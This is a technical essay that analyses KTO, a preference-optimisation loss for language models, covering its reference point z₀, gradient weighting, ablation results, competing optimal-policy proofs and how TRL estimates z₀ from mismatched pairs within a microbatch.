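Where DPO uses one rejected answer as the baseline, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written to the same prompt. KTO's reference point is therefore the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy,

z₀ = E[ r_θ(x, Y′) ], with Y′ drawn from π_θ

The value of an answer is then

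v(x, y) = λ_D · σ( β(r_θ(x, y) − z₀) ) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r_θ(x, y)) ) if y is undesirable

and the KTO loss is the average over the data of

λ_y − v(x, y)

The positive constants λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and λ_y stands for whichever applies. The λ_y in front of v only keeps the loss from going negative. At the first step of training, the implied rewards and z₀ are all zero, so every example has a loss of ½. The loss approaches zero as desirable answers rise far above z₀ and undesirable answers fall far below it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) restates the formula unchanged as the starting point for its own method.

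### An answer against the model's own average

The difference r_θ − z₀ averages zero over the model's own answers to a prompt. A positive difference therefore means that training has raised an answer's log-probability by more than the average increase across the answers the model now writes.

This reference point also removes the partition function. Under the optimal policy an answer's implied reward is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), where r(x, y) is the true reward. The average over the policy's own answers contains the same log Z(x), so the term cancels:

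r_θ(x, y) − z₀ = ( r(x, y) − E[ r(x, Y′) ] ) / β

In the toy case with true rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the implied rewards were +0.38 and −0.62, and the policy gave the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. That makes z₀ about 0.11, and subtracting it from the implied rewards gives +0.27 and −0.73. Subtracting the average true reward, 0.73, from the true rewards gives the same values. An exact z₀ for each prompt therefore cancels the partition function for single answers, as subtracting the rejected answer's implied reward does for pairs. In practice, KTO estimates one value from each microbatch and shares it among the prompts, so differences between their partition functions remain.

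The cancellation also limits the theorem about shifts in reward, which Ethayarajh and colleagues prove only for a fixed z₀. The theorem applies to a person with a fixed standard of quality, but not to the person the KTO paper uses to motivate z₀, whose standard is the model's average answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. In 214 comparisons for each method, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's own answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. With GPT-4 as judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. But the theorem shows only that preference data cannot determine how much people value an answer, not that KTO recovers this value. KTO also learns from implied rewards, and these are the same for every reward function in an equivalence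 class.

### The gradient weight

Let z = r_θ − z₀. The loss of a desirable answer is λ_D(1 − σ(βz)), and that of an undesirable answer is λ_U σ(βz), because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the gradient for one example is

∓ λ_y · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

with the minus sign for desirable answers and the plus sign for undesirable ones.

The formula has no term for the gradient of z₀ because KTO's code treats z₀ as a constant in each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this makes training more stable, and that z₀ "exists purely to control the loss saturation". For a single example, z₀ affects only the size of the gradient. It can still change the direction of the whole update, which sums gradients of different sizes from many examples.

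The next table gives σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) for the four invented answers, with β = 0.1. It leaves out the common factor β, so its scale is ten times that of the earlier table.

| Answer | Label | Implied reward (nats) | Weight at z₀ = 0 | Weight at z₀ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | desirable | +20 | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| B | desirable | +5 | 0.235 | 0.197 |
| C | undesirable | −15 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| D | undesirable | −40 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
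| A and B together | | | 0.340 | 0.432 |
| C and D together | | | 0.167 | 0.049 |

A high reference point leaves the undesirable answers with little influence. The desirable answers have twice their weight at z₀ = 0 and almost nine times their weight at z₀ = 15, although the total hardly changes. The asymmetry arises because a KL divergence is never negative. Training lowers the implied rewards of undesirable answers, and a rising z₀ moves the reference point even further from them. The rewards of desirable answers move in the same direction as z₀, so they stay closer to it.

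The coefficients λ_D and λ_U can counteract this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the ratio of λ_D n_D to λ_U n_U is between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. The rule accounts for the number of examples but not for their gradient weights. The four answers satisfy it with both coefficients at 1, yet the ratio of the weights is 2.0 or 8.8, depending on z₀. At z₀ = 15, λ_U would have to rise to 8.8 to give the two sides equal weight.

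KTO also gives little weight to answers far on the wrong side of the reference point, where DPO's weight is largest. A desirable answer whose probability has not changed has the maximum weight of 0.25 at z₀ = 0. The weight falls to 0.149 at z₀ = 15 and 0.018 at z₀ = 40, so such an answer has almost no effect on the next update once the model has drifted a long way. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps when the data contain errors, because a "desirable" answer far below the reference point may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but necessary, and so underfit. To counter this, they suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data.

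The effect in all these cases depends on the product βz₀. The paper's recommended β is 0.1 for most purposes, but up to 0.5 when the reference policy is already a strong chat model. At β = 0.5, a z₀ of 15 nats reduces the weight of an unchanged desirable answer to 0.0006, so a reference point that is harmless at a low β can remove almost all of the same examples' influence on training at a higher one.

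### Does a rise in drift stop progress?

Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuition for the purpose of z₀. If the model raises the reward of a desirable example "in a blunt manner", the KL term also rises and "no progress is made". They argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what makes the answer desirable, because only then can its reward rise while the KL term stays flat.

The claim is correct for the value of the loss. Suppose A's implied reward rises from 20 to 30 nats while z₀ rises from 15 to 25. A is still 5 nats above the reference point, so its loss stays at 0.378.

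A's gradient weight also stays at 0.235, so the next update raises A's probability as strongly as the last one did. Had z₀ stayed at 15, the weight would have dropped to 0.149. The rise in drift therefore delays the saturation that would have held A back. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the push on desirable answers fades to 7% of its maximum at +40 nats; with z₀ = 15, it does so at +55. For undesirable answers, the point where the push fades to 7% moves from −40 to −25.

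A real penalty on drift would need a gradient through z₀. For a desirable answer, the extra gradient term would lower z₀, as the intuition requires. For an undesirable answer, it would raise z₀, because a higher z₀ makes the answer look worse by comparison and so reduces its loss. The two terms would cancel if both kinds of answer had the same total weight, and if the undesirable ones had more, the loss would reward drift. This is another reason to leave the gradient out, in addition to the stability that the paper mentions.

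The intuition holds in a weaker form. The loss saturates for desirable answers that gain more than the average, so z₀ shifts training effort towards those that only keep pace with it, which the model does not yet favour over its usual output. This changes how much each example counts, but it does not resist a blunt change.

An experiment in the appendix of the KTO paper is consistent with this reading, though it had a different purpose. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with KTO on desirable examples only. The gradient is then the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with a different weight on each example. At β = 0.01 the weights are almost equal, since an answer 20 nats from the reference point still gets 99% of the maximum weight. If z₀ also affected what the model learns in some other way, the results should differ from those of fine-tuning. KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks at this β, and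 fine-tuning on the same data averaged 29.7. At β = 0.1, where the weights differ more, KTO averaged 31.1.

### What happened without z₀

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the reference point directly by fixing it at zero and leaving the rest of the loss unchanged. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, for one pass on UltraFeedback. Since UltraFeedback consists of pairs, they labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected answer undesirable. The table gives the result alongside other changes to the loss. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH difficult reasoning tasks, MMLU multiple-choice questions on many subjects, HumanEval programming tasks and TydiQA questions in several languages.

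| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
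| KTO, logarithmic value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

Without z₀, the model lost 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and 2.2 on TydiQA, and its other scores changed by less than half a point. It still did far better than the DPO model on GSM8K. Keeping only one answer from each pair, which halves the data, lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by about as much as removing z₀ did. Changing the shape of the value curve lowered scores much more.

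The paper reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars for these scores. Every GSM8K score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be on a test of 200 questions. If the test had 200 questions, the loss of 4.0 points is eight questions, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. The BBH score also dropped, so the evidence favours keeping z₀, but only slightly.

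The ablation also does not show why z₀ might help. Setting it to zero shifts weight from desirable to undesirable answers, and BBH was very sensitive to that balance. With z₀ in place, changing λ_D from 1 to 0.75 lowered the BBH score to 50.6, and changing it to 1.33 lowered it to 45.4. The paper does not include a run with z₀ = 0 and readjusted coefficients, which would have shown whether the baseline has to follow the model's drift or merely happened to set a better balance.

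The learning rate is another reason to expect a small effect here. Except where they state otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran their experiments at DPO's usual learning rate, which is lower than the one they recommend for KTO. At a lower rate the model drifts less, so z₀ stays close to zero.

### KTO without a reference policy

In another variant, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the reference policy with a uniform distribution. Its constant probability appears both in the implied reward and in the average, so it cancels, and

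r_θ − z₀ = log π_θ(y | x) + H

where H is the entropy of the trained policy, the average of −log π_θ over its own answers. The paper prints a minus sign in front of H, but its definitions lead to a plus. The sign matters a great deal. If the model's answers have an average log-probability of −100 nats, H is 100, and an average answer is at zero with the plus sign and at −200 with the minus sign.

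The loss still compares an answer with the model's own average, but it now compares log-probabilities rather than changes in them. Length therefore has a direct effect, as in the pairwise losses that drop the reference policy. Suppose that each token lowers an answer's log-probability by one nat and the model's answers average 200 tokens. A 300-token answer is then 100 nats below the reference point, and at β = 0.1 its weight is below 0.0001, whatever its quality.

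With λ_D = 1.75 this variant did worse than standard KTO on five of the six benchmarks and better on TydiQA. It matched or beat ORPO, the pairwise loss without a reference policy, on every benchmark except TydiQA. But it was sensitive to its coefficients, and its scores on GSM8K and BBH fell by several points with λ_D at 1.5 or 2.0. This might well happen because length can push many answers into saturation, though the paper does not investigate the cause.

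### The learning rate

The best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the reference-adjusted reward, r_θ − z₀, which tends to be much smaller in KTO and so requires a higher learning rate to compensate. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, against a DPO default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They found performance more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting.

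The explanation makes more sense as a statement about distance than about weight, because a small difference from the reference point gives an example more weight. If training raises the preferred answer by 10 nats and lowers the rejected one by 10, DPO's margin is 20 nats, while in KTO with z₀ near zero each answer is 10 nats from the reference point. KTO therefore has to move the same answers twice as far to reach the same point on the logistic curve.

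The weights also differ by a factor of two at the first step, when an answer has a weight of β/4 in KTO and β/2 in DPO. This second factor probably matters less than it seems, because RMSProp and AdamW, the optimisers in these experiments, divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The arithmetic therefore accounts for the lower end of the range from 2 to 10, while the upper end is an empirical finding.

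The paper also describes a fall in the implied rewards of both desirable and undesirable answers as a sign that the learning rate is too high, since only the rewards of undesirable answers should fall. In DPO, preferred answers can lose probability without affecting the loss. In KTO, a fall in a desirable answer's reward always raises that answer's loss unless z₀ also falls, but once the reward is far below z₀, the answer's weight is too small to raise the reward again.

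### Where training would end

If its assumptions hold, DPO is known to lead to the optimal policy of the older reinforcement-learning objective. For KTO, the two published accounts disagree about which policy training leads to.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, start from the distributions that produced the labelled answers. For one prompt, let p₊(y) be the share of answer y among the desirable answers and p₋(y) its share among the undesirable ones. With coefficients of 1, and with the average loss of the desirable answers added to that of the undesirable ones, the loss is

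1 − Σ_y ( p₊(y) − p₋(y) ) · σ( β(r_θ(x, y) − z₀) )

For a fixed z₀ this is linear in each σ, so the best σ is at one end of its range, 1 for answers that are more common among the desirable ones and 0 for answers that are more common among the undesirable ones. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy keeps an answer if p₊/p₋ is above 1 and gives it no probability if the ratio is below 1. An answer with a ratio of 1.01 is therefore treated the same as one with a ratio of 100. In DPO, by contrast, a 60% majority moves the two answers of a pair only a finite distance apart.

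The lowest possible loss is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In an invented example, a prompt has three answers, P, Q and S, that are equally likely under the reference policy. P makes up 60% of the desirable answers and 20% of the undesirable ones, Q makes up 30% of both, and S makes up 10% and 50%. The threshold policy always produces P. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the lowest possible loss is 0.6.

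That policy does not reach the bound if z₀ is the KL divergence. P's probability has risen from ⅓ to 1, so its implied reward is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Since the model writes nothing else, z₀ is also 1.10 nats. P's reward therefore equals the reference point, so its σ is ½ and the loss is 0.8. Other policies also fail to reach the bound, because the differences r_θ − z₀ average zero over the model's own answers, and a policy cannot give nearly all its probability to answers that are far above its own average. Haldar and colleagues define z₀ as the KL divergence, multiplied by β because their rewards include it, but their proof treats it as a constant. The policy could approach the bound if that constant were far below zero, but a KL divergence is never negative.

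With answers of realistic length, the loss can also come close to its minimum while most of the model's output stays the same. Suppose a desirable answer has a log-probability of −200 nats under the reference policy, and training raises its probability to 1%. Its implied reward is then about 195 nats. Because the model still writes it so rarely, z₀ is only about 2 nats, so the example is completely saturated. The other 99% of the model's output may not have changed at all. The threshold rule doesn't specify what the model should do there, because texts that appear in neither set have no ratio p₊/p₋.

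The straight-line form does explain a result about disagreement. When annotators disagree about two answers, the optimal DPO policy can still favour the minority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the prompt has only these two answers, every KTO update with equal coefficients raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the other, because each answer gets more labels from the majority than from the minority. The proof holds z₀ constant during the update, as the training code does. The result is the same for any finite z₀, since the reference point only affects how fast the change happens.

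In the other account, *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), which uses KTO as one part of a larger method, claims that KTO has the same optimal policy as DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback if both coefficients are 1 and the data contain equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. The proof first applies log(q/(1 − q)), the inverse of σ, to the value of each answer, which gives β(r_θ − z₀) for desirable answers and β(z₀ − r_θ) for undesirable ones. In a balanced average, z₀ appears equally often with each sign and cancels. This leaves β/2 times the amount by which the average reward of the desirable answers exceeds that of the undesirable ones.

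The first step of the proof is weak because the inverse of σ preserves the order of single values but not the order of averages. Two answers with values of 0.6 and 0.6 have a higher average than two with 0.99 and 0.15 (0.6 against 0.57), but after the transformation the second pair has the higher average, 1.43 against 0.41. So a policy that is best by the transformed average may not be best by KTO's loss. Although z₀ disappears from the proof, it remains in KTO's gradient, where it sets the weight of every example.

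Badrinath and colleagues in effect maximise KTO with a linear value. With that loss, every example keeps the same weight throughout training, and the reference point has no effect. This variant scored 6.1 on BBH in the ablation, against 52.6 for standard KTO. The evaluation by Badrinath and colleagues does not suggest that KTO and DPO converge to the same model either. With GPT-4 as judge, the KTO version of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the dataset's preferred answers 11.7% of the time, against 18.6% for the DPO version. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO did better, at 41.8% against 36.1% for DPO. These models had seen the data only once, so they may have been far from any optimum.

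The threshold account better describes KTO's loss at any one step, when z₀ is fixed, but a long run won't necessarily end at the threshold policy. The code updates z₀ without differentiating through it, so each step follows the gradient of a slightly different loss, and neither proof covers a sequence of such steps.

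## How KTO estimates its reference point from a batch

KTO's reference point is an average over answers that the model in training would write. Computing it as defined would mean generating new answers token by token after every update, because each update changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues rule this out as too slow. Scoring an existing answer takes only one forward pass, so they estimate the average from the answers already in the microbatch, pairing each with a prompt it was not written for.

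### From mismatched pairs to one shared number

Suppose a microbatch holds m examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_m, y_m). The estimator shifts the answers by one place, so that x₁ gets y₂, x₂ gets y₃ and so on, until x_m gets y₁. The trained policy and the reference policy both score these m mismatched pairs. The estimate is the average of the log-ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) · Σᵢ log [ π_θ(yⱼ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yⱼ | xᵢ) ] )

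where j = i + 1, except that the last prompt gets the first answer. Programmers call the replacement of negative values by zero clamping. Every example in the microbatch, desirable or undesirable, then uses the same ẑ₀ in its loss.

The estimate is exact at the first step, when all log-ratios are 0. Its errors appear as training moves the model.

This table extends the four-answer example to show how the estimator works. It lists an invented log-ratio for each answer after each of the two prompts. A and C answer prompt 1, and B and D answer prompt 2. Each answer's log-ratio after its own prompt is the implied reward given earlier.

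| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after prompt 1 | +20 | −2 | −15 | +1 |
| after prompt 2 | +55 | +5 | +6 | −40 |

If the microbatch is ordered A, B, C, D, its prompts are 1, 2, 1, 2. The shift pairs B with prompt 1 (log-ratio −2), C with prompt 2 (+6), D with prompt 1 (+1) and A with prompt 2 (+55). The four log-ratios sum to 60, so ẑ₀ is 60/4 = 15 nats. At this reference point, the two desirable answers together have almost nine times the weight of the undesirable ones.

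One pair supplies 55 of the 60 nats, and the other three average 5/3 nats. If the microbatch had 64 examples and the 60 additional pairs also averaged 5/3 nats, the estimate would drop to 160/64 = 2.5 nats. The desirable answers would then have a combined weight of 0.372 and the undesirable ones 0.140, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 8.8, even though the model and the four answers are the same.

The order of the examples can matter as much as their number. With the order A, C, B, D, the prompts are 1, 1, 2, 2, so the shift pairs prompt 1 with C and prompt 2 with D, which are answers to those prompts. The log-ratios become −15, −2, −40 and +55. Their average is −0.5, which the clamp raises to 0, and the ratio of the weights falls to 2.0. These calculations only illustrate the arithmetic and do not show how often a real microbatch produces such extremes.

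### What the mismatched answers measure

The code already has the implied rewards of the matched answers, so averaging those would avoid the extra forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use them because people have often picked these answers as prime examples of good or bad output, so their rewards are unusually high or low. Training also changes these rewards directly. With only A and B in the microbatch, the matched average would be 12.5, halfway between their rewards, and whichever answer had gained less would count as a loss however much it had gained.

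The model would almost never write a mismatched answer, such as a sorting algorithm in reply to a request for a soup recipe. Such an answer would therefore count for almost nothing in the true KL divergence, but the estimator gives it the same weight as any other answer. The average mostly reflects how training has changed the probability of texts like those in the dataset, whatever the prompt. For example, training may have made a formal tone or numbered lists more likely.

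This is also why the average can be negative although a KL divergence can't. In the toy case with two answers, the KL divergence is 0.11 nats, but the average over the reference policy's answers is −0.12. The answer in a mismatched pair comes from a dataset and belongs to a different prompt, so the average isn't guaranteed to be positive even in an infinitely large microbatch.

The formula for the optimal policy indicates how low the average log-ratio of the mismatched pairs could go. Under that policy, every answer has a log-ratio of r/β − log Z(x), where r is its true reward. Suppose the model's own answers have an average reward of 1, an off-topic answer has a reward of −1, and β is 0.1. The off-topic answer's log-ratio is then 2/0.1 = 20 nats below the true reference point, so the clamp sets the estimate to 0 unless the true reference point exceeds 20 nats. A real run may never get near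 this state, because no example in the data labels an off-topic answer as bad, and training changes the log-ratios of mismatched pairs only as a side effect of training on matched ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the estimate as biased but convenient, and they defend the bias with another idea from psychology, the availability heuristic. They argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, because people do not know the full range of what a model might write. People would give too much weight to answers they had recently judged, whether or not those answers suited the prompt. This analogy explains why a dataset's answers might form someone's standard, but it hardly supports the details of the estimator. Which examples share a microbatch depends on the data order and the machine's memory, and the annotators may have judged those examples months apart.

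The KTO paper allows zero in place of the estimate only if the model has already gone through ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers that KTO then uses as desirable feedback, and that fine-tuned model is the reference policy. The estimate then quickly approaches zero. Because the model has already learned to produce desirable answers, KTO mainly shifts probability from undesirable answers to various other texts.

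Suppose the undesirable answers to a prompt have a total probability of 1% under the reference policy. If training moves all of it to the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, each of those probabilities grows by a factor of 1/0.99, and the KL divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Yet the implied rewards of the undesirable answers may have fallen by tens of nats.

Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the estimate may even be too low in such a run, because the model may learn to avoid undesirable answers after any prompt, including the mismatched ones. They consider the estimate necessary when KTO does not follow such fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning data are not a subset of the KTO data.

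### Noise and the bias from clamping

The clamp removes impossible values but adds its own bias, as the KTO paper acknowledges. If the averages scatter around zero, the clamp raises the negative ones to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the mean of the clamped values is above zero.

A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Assume that the log-ratios of the mismatched pairs are independent, with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, and that their average over m pairs follows a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the average is τ = s/√m. The mean after clamping is

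∫₀^∞ t · exp( −t²/(2τ²) ) / ( τ√(2π) ) dt = τ/√(2π) = s/√(2πm)

If we assume a standard deviation of s = 20 nats, the bias is 5.6 nats for m = 2 pairs, 4.0 for m = 4 and 1.0 for m = 64. Halving the bias takes four times as many pairs. The four invented log-ratios, in the order A, B, C, D, have a standard deviation of about 27, so the bias would be larger with those numbers.

The clamp does make individual estimates more accurate. In the same model, it lowers their standard deviation from τ to 0.58τ and halves their mean squared error around zero. It can never move an estimate further from the true KL divergence, because that divergence is never negative and the clamp only changes negative averages, which it raises to zero. Over many updates, however, the clamp biases the reference point upward. Without it, estimates would be too high in some microbatches and too low in others, so their errors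 would tend to cancel.

The effect of a few nats of bias depends on β and on how far the examples have moved. If β = 0.1, a desirable answer at +20 nats and an undesirable one at −20 both have a weight of 0.105 when the reference point is 0. When the reference point is 4 nats, the bias for m = 4, the desirable answer has a weight of 0.140 and the undesirable one 0.076, a ratio of 1.8. An answer that hasn't moved loses only 4% of its weight, but with β = 0.5 it would lose 58%.

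All examples in a microbatch share the same reference-point estimate, ẑ₀, so its random error does not cancel within the microbatch. If ẑ₀ is 15 nats too high, it is too high for every answer in the microbatch, desirable or undesirable.

### The formula in the BCO paper, and the code

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCO, another method for single answers labeled good or bad, and compared it with KTO. Its appendix gives a different formula for KTO's reference point. For an example (x, y), the formula pairs the prompt x with every other answer in the batch, averages the log-ratios, and again clamps the result at zero.

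Each of the four answers would then have its own reference point. For A, the formula averages B, C and D after prompt 1, which gives (−2 − 15 + 1)/3 = −5.3, and the clamp raises this to 0. The reference points for B, C and D are 7.0, 6.3 and 22. This version would make fuller use of the batch and account for differences between prompts, but it needs m(m − 1) scored pairs instead of m, which is 4,032 instead of 64 for a microbatch of 64.

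The same paper states that all its DPO and KTO experiments used TRL, Hugging Face's training library. A 2025 copy of TRL's KTO code scores one mismatched answer per example, as the KTO paper describes, and contains no such average over one prompt. If the version that Jung and colleagues ran worked the same way, their KTO results come from the shifted pairs, and the formula in their appendix does not describe what they ran.

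TRL shifts the answers in the opposite direction from the KTO paper, though. Each prompt gets the answer of the example before it, and the first prompt gets the last answer. A comment further down in the same file describes a third rule, which reverses the order of the answers so that the last prompt gets the first one. The comment may be left over from an earlier version. The table applies all three rules to the order A, C, B, D.

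| Rule | Log-ratios (nats) | Average | Reference point | Desirable weight ÷ undesirable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next answer (KTO paper) | −15, −2, −40, +55 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| previous answer (TRL code) | +1, +20, +6, +5 | 8 | 8 | 4.6 |
| reversed order (TRL comment) | +1, −2, +6, +55 | 15 | 15 | 8.8 |

TRL's rule pairs A and B with their own prompts, whereas the paper's rule does so with C and D. Reversing the order happens to avoid all such pairings here, but in a microbatch of odd size it would pair the middle answer with its own prompt. The direction of the shift matters when answers to the same prompt are adjacent, but on well-shuffled data in which every prompt occurs once, the two shifts are equally good on average.

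TRL builds the mismatched pairs before training begins. It cuts the dataset into blocks the size of one device's batch, shifts the answers within each block, and stores the results as extra columns beside the original examples. Because neither the pairs nor the reference policy changes, TRL can also compute that policy's scores for the pairs once and store them. During training, it scores the pairs without tracking gradients, so the extra forward pass takes less compute than a full training step on the same examples.

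### Several devices, several steps

Training on several devices splits each step's examples among them. In the 2025 code, each device averages its own log-ratios, then the code averages those results across devices and applies the clamp. The mismatched pairs never cross between devices, but the estimate covers all of them. Clamping last helps because it lets negative averages offset positive ones. If one device has an average of +10 and another −10, the pooled estimate is 0, whereas clamping on each device first would give 5.

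KTO computes a separate ẑ₀ at each gradient accumulation step, so accumulation does not pool examples across steps to estimate the reference point. The weights that result from each ẑ₀ are already part of the gradients when the code adds them up. In the DPO example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, eight steps with four examples per device can simulate a batch of 32 because each pair has its own reference point.

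Splitting the four answers into two microbatches, A with B and C with D, and accumulating the gradients changes the answers' relative weights. The first microbatch has log-ratios of −2 and +55, so its estimate is 26.5. The second has +1 and +6, so its estimate is 3.5. The two estimates average 15, which was the estimate for the undivided microbatch. But A and B now have a combined weight of 0.319 and C and D have 0.130, a ratio of 2.5, compared with 8.8 before the split.

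The more even ratio is a coincidence of these numbers, so it doesn't recommend small microbatches. The bias from clamping shows the systematic part. For an effective batch of 32 and the same assumed s of 20 nats:

| How the code processes 32 examples | Pairs per estimate | Standard deviation before clamping | Bias from clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| one device, 16 steps of 2 | 2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| one device, 8 steps of 4 | 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
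| eight devices with 4 each, one step | 32 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Averaging eight estimates that are each biased upward by 4.0 nats still leaves a bias of 4.0 nats. Two teams that report the same effective batch size, learning rate and β may therefore train with different reference points if one has more devices. A report on a KTO run should state how many pairs were used for each estimate. If the code pools as TRL's did in 2025, this is the number of examples per device times the number of devices.

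The estimator needs at least two examples in each microbatch. With only one, the shift pairs the answer with its own prompt, and the estimate is the answer's own implied reward or zero, whichever is larger. A alone would have a reference point of 20, and D alone would have a reference point of 0. A's difference from its reference point would stay at 0 however much further its probability rose, so any desirable answer with a positive implied reward would keep the maximum weight. TRL's code stops with an error if the batch size per device is 1, and the error message gives this reason. The code checks only the setting, so if the dataset's length leaves a single example for the final block, the 2025 version still pairs that example's answer with its own prompt.

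TRL logs the pooled and clamped estimate as "kl". A run that logs about 4 nats at four pairs per step could have a true mean of zero if its log-ratios vary as widely as those in the table. Moving to more devices may likewise lower "kl" by reducing noise, without any change in the model's drift.

### Batches that do not represent the data

More pairs reduce noise only if the pairs are a fair sample. The order of the dataset determines which answers are in the same microbatch, because TRL's 2025 code reads the examples without shuffling them. The current edition of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* manual page still requires sequential sampling whenever the loss estimates the KL term, so that the mismatched pairs stay stable across a batch. According to a note in the code, the estimate works best if the mismatched answers in a batch are the same ones that the loss is evaluating. Shuffling during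 training would break this match, since each example would keep its mismatched answer while the other examples from its original block moved to different batches.

One consequence is that the same examples share a microbatch in every pass over the data, so an unlucky microbatch recurs. Another is that shuffling a dataset of preference pairs beforehand does not shuffle the individual answers. TRL splits each pair into a desirable and an undesirable answer, and in the 2025 code the trainer does this without shuffling afterwards.

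This is why the order of the rows after the split matters. The example in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* turns two pairs into four rows and prints only the first, the preferred answer to the first prompt. The second row could be the rejected answer to the same prompt or the preferred answer to the next one, and each order distorts the estimate differently.

If the two answers to a prompt are adjacent in the batch, many supposedly mismatched answers are paired with their own prompts. In a microbatch of two, all of them are. The reference point for A and C would then be the midpoint of their implied rewards, (20 − 15)/2 = 2.5. BCO deliberately uses such a midpoint, in the form of a running average. For B and D the midpoint is −17.5, which the clamp raises to 0.

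If all the preferred answers come first, most microbatches contain a single class. In the split into A, B and C, D, for example, the desirable answers had a reference point of 26.5 and the undesirable ones 3.5. There is reason to expect a difference in the same direction in real runs. Suppose every desirable answer opens politely, and training has made polite openings more probable after any prompt. In a microbatch of desirable answers, the opening adds as much to the mismatched log-ratios as to the matched ones, so it cancels when the reference point is subtracted. The desirable answers stay near their reference point, and training keeps making the polite opening more probable long after this effect would have saturated in a mixed batch.

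If single-class microbatches fill the whole effective batch, one update also only raises probabilities and another only lowers them, which no estimator could fix. Users can avoid both orders by converting the pairs themselves and shuffling the single answers before starting the trainer. Printing the first few hundred labels is enough to see whether the classes alternate.

A microbatch on one topic raises a similar problem, because its answers can be nearly interchangeable. Short refusals of unsafe requests are the clearest case. "I can't help with that" suits almost any unsafe prompt, so its log-ratio after another such prompt is close to its implied reward with its own prompt. The mismatched average then behaves like the matched average that the estimator is meant to avoid. If the other examples in the microbatch are recipes and programs, the same refusal doesn't fit their prompts, and its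 log-ratio may be very different.

Jung and colleagues tested KTO on data in which topic and label were correlated. In one experiment, they took most of the desirable answers from a set of user conversations in UltraFeedback and most of the undesirable ones from a set of instruction tasks in the same dataset. They varied the share of the data in which a prompt had both a desirable and an undesirable answer. When that share was 25%, KTO made a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model worse on the instruction tasks. In a second experiment, they labelled answers by their helpfulness scores, so that some topics had mostly desirable answers and others mostly undesirable ones, and KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of three datasets.

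These results show that KTO is sensitive to such data, at least with a small model, but they don't show that the estimator causes the failure. When a topic appears mainly with undesirable answers, KTO lowers probabilities on that topic in most updates, and it would do this even with an exact reference point. The appendix gives a batch size of 64 but not how it was divided among devices and steps. Separating the estimator's effect from that of the data would require training on the same data with the same effective batch and changing only the number or choice of mismatched pairs.

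Long answers also distort the estimate, because KTO adds up the log-ratios of an answer's tokens without dividing by length. Suppose training has made text of the dataset's kind more probable by 0.02 nats per token, whatever the prompt. An answer of 200 tokens then has a mismatched log-ratio of 4 nats, and one of 2,000 tokens has 40. A microbatch with three of the short answers and one long one has a reference point of 13 nats, whereas four short answers would give 4. The long answer therefore makes the three short ones, whose own rewards are likely to be small, look much worse relative to the reference point.

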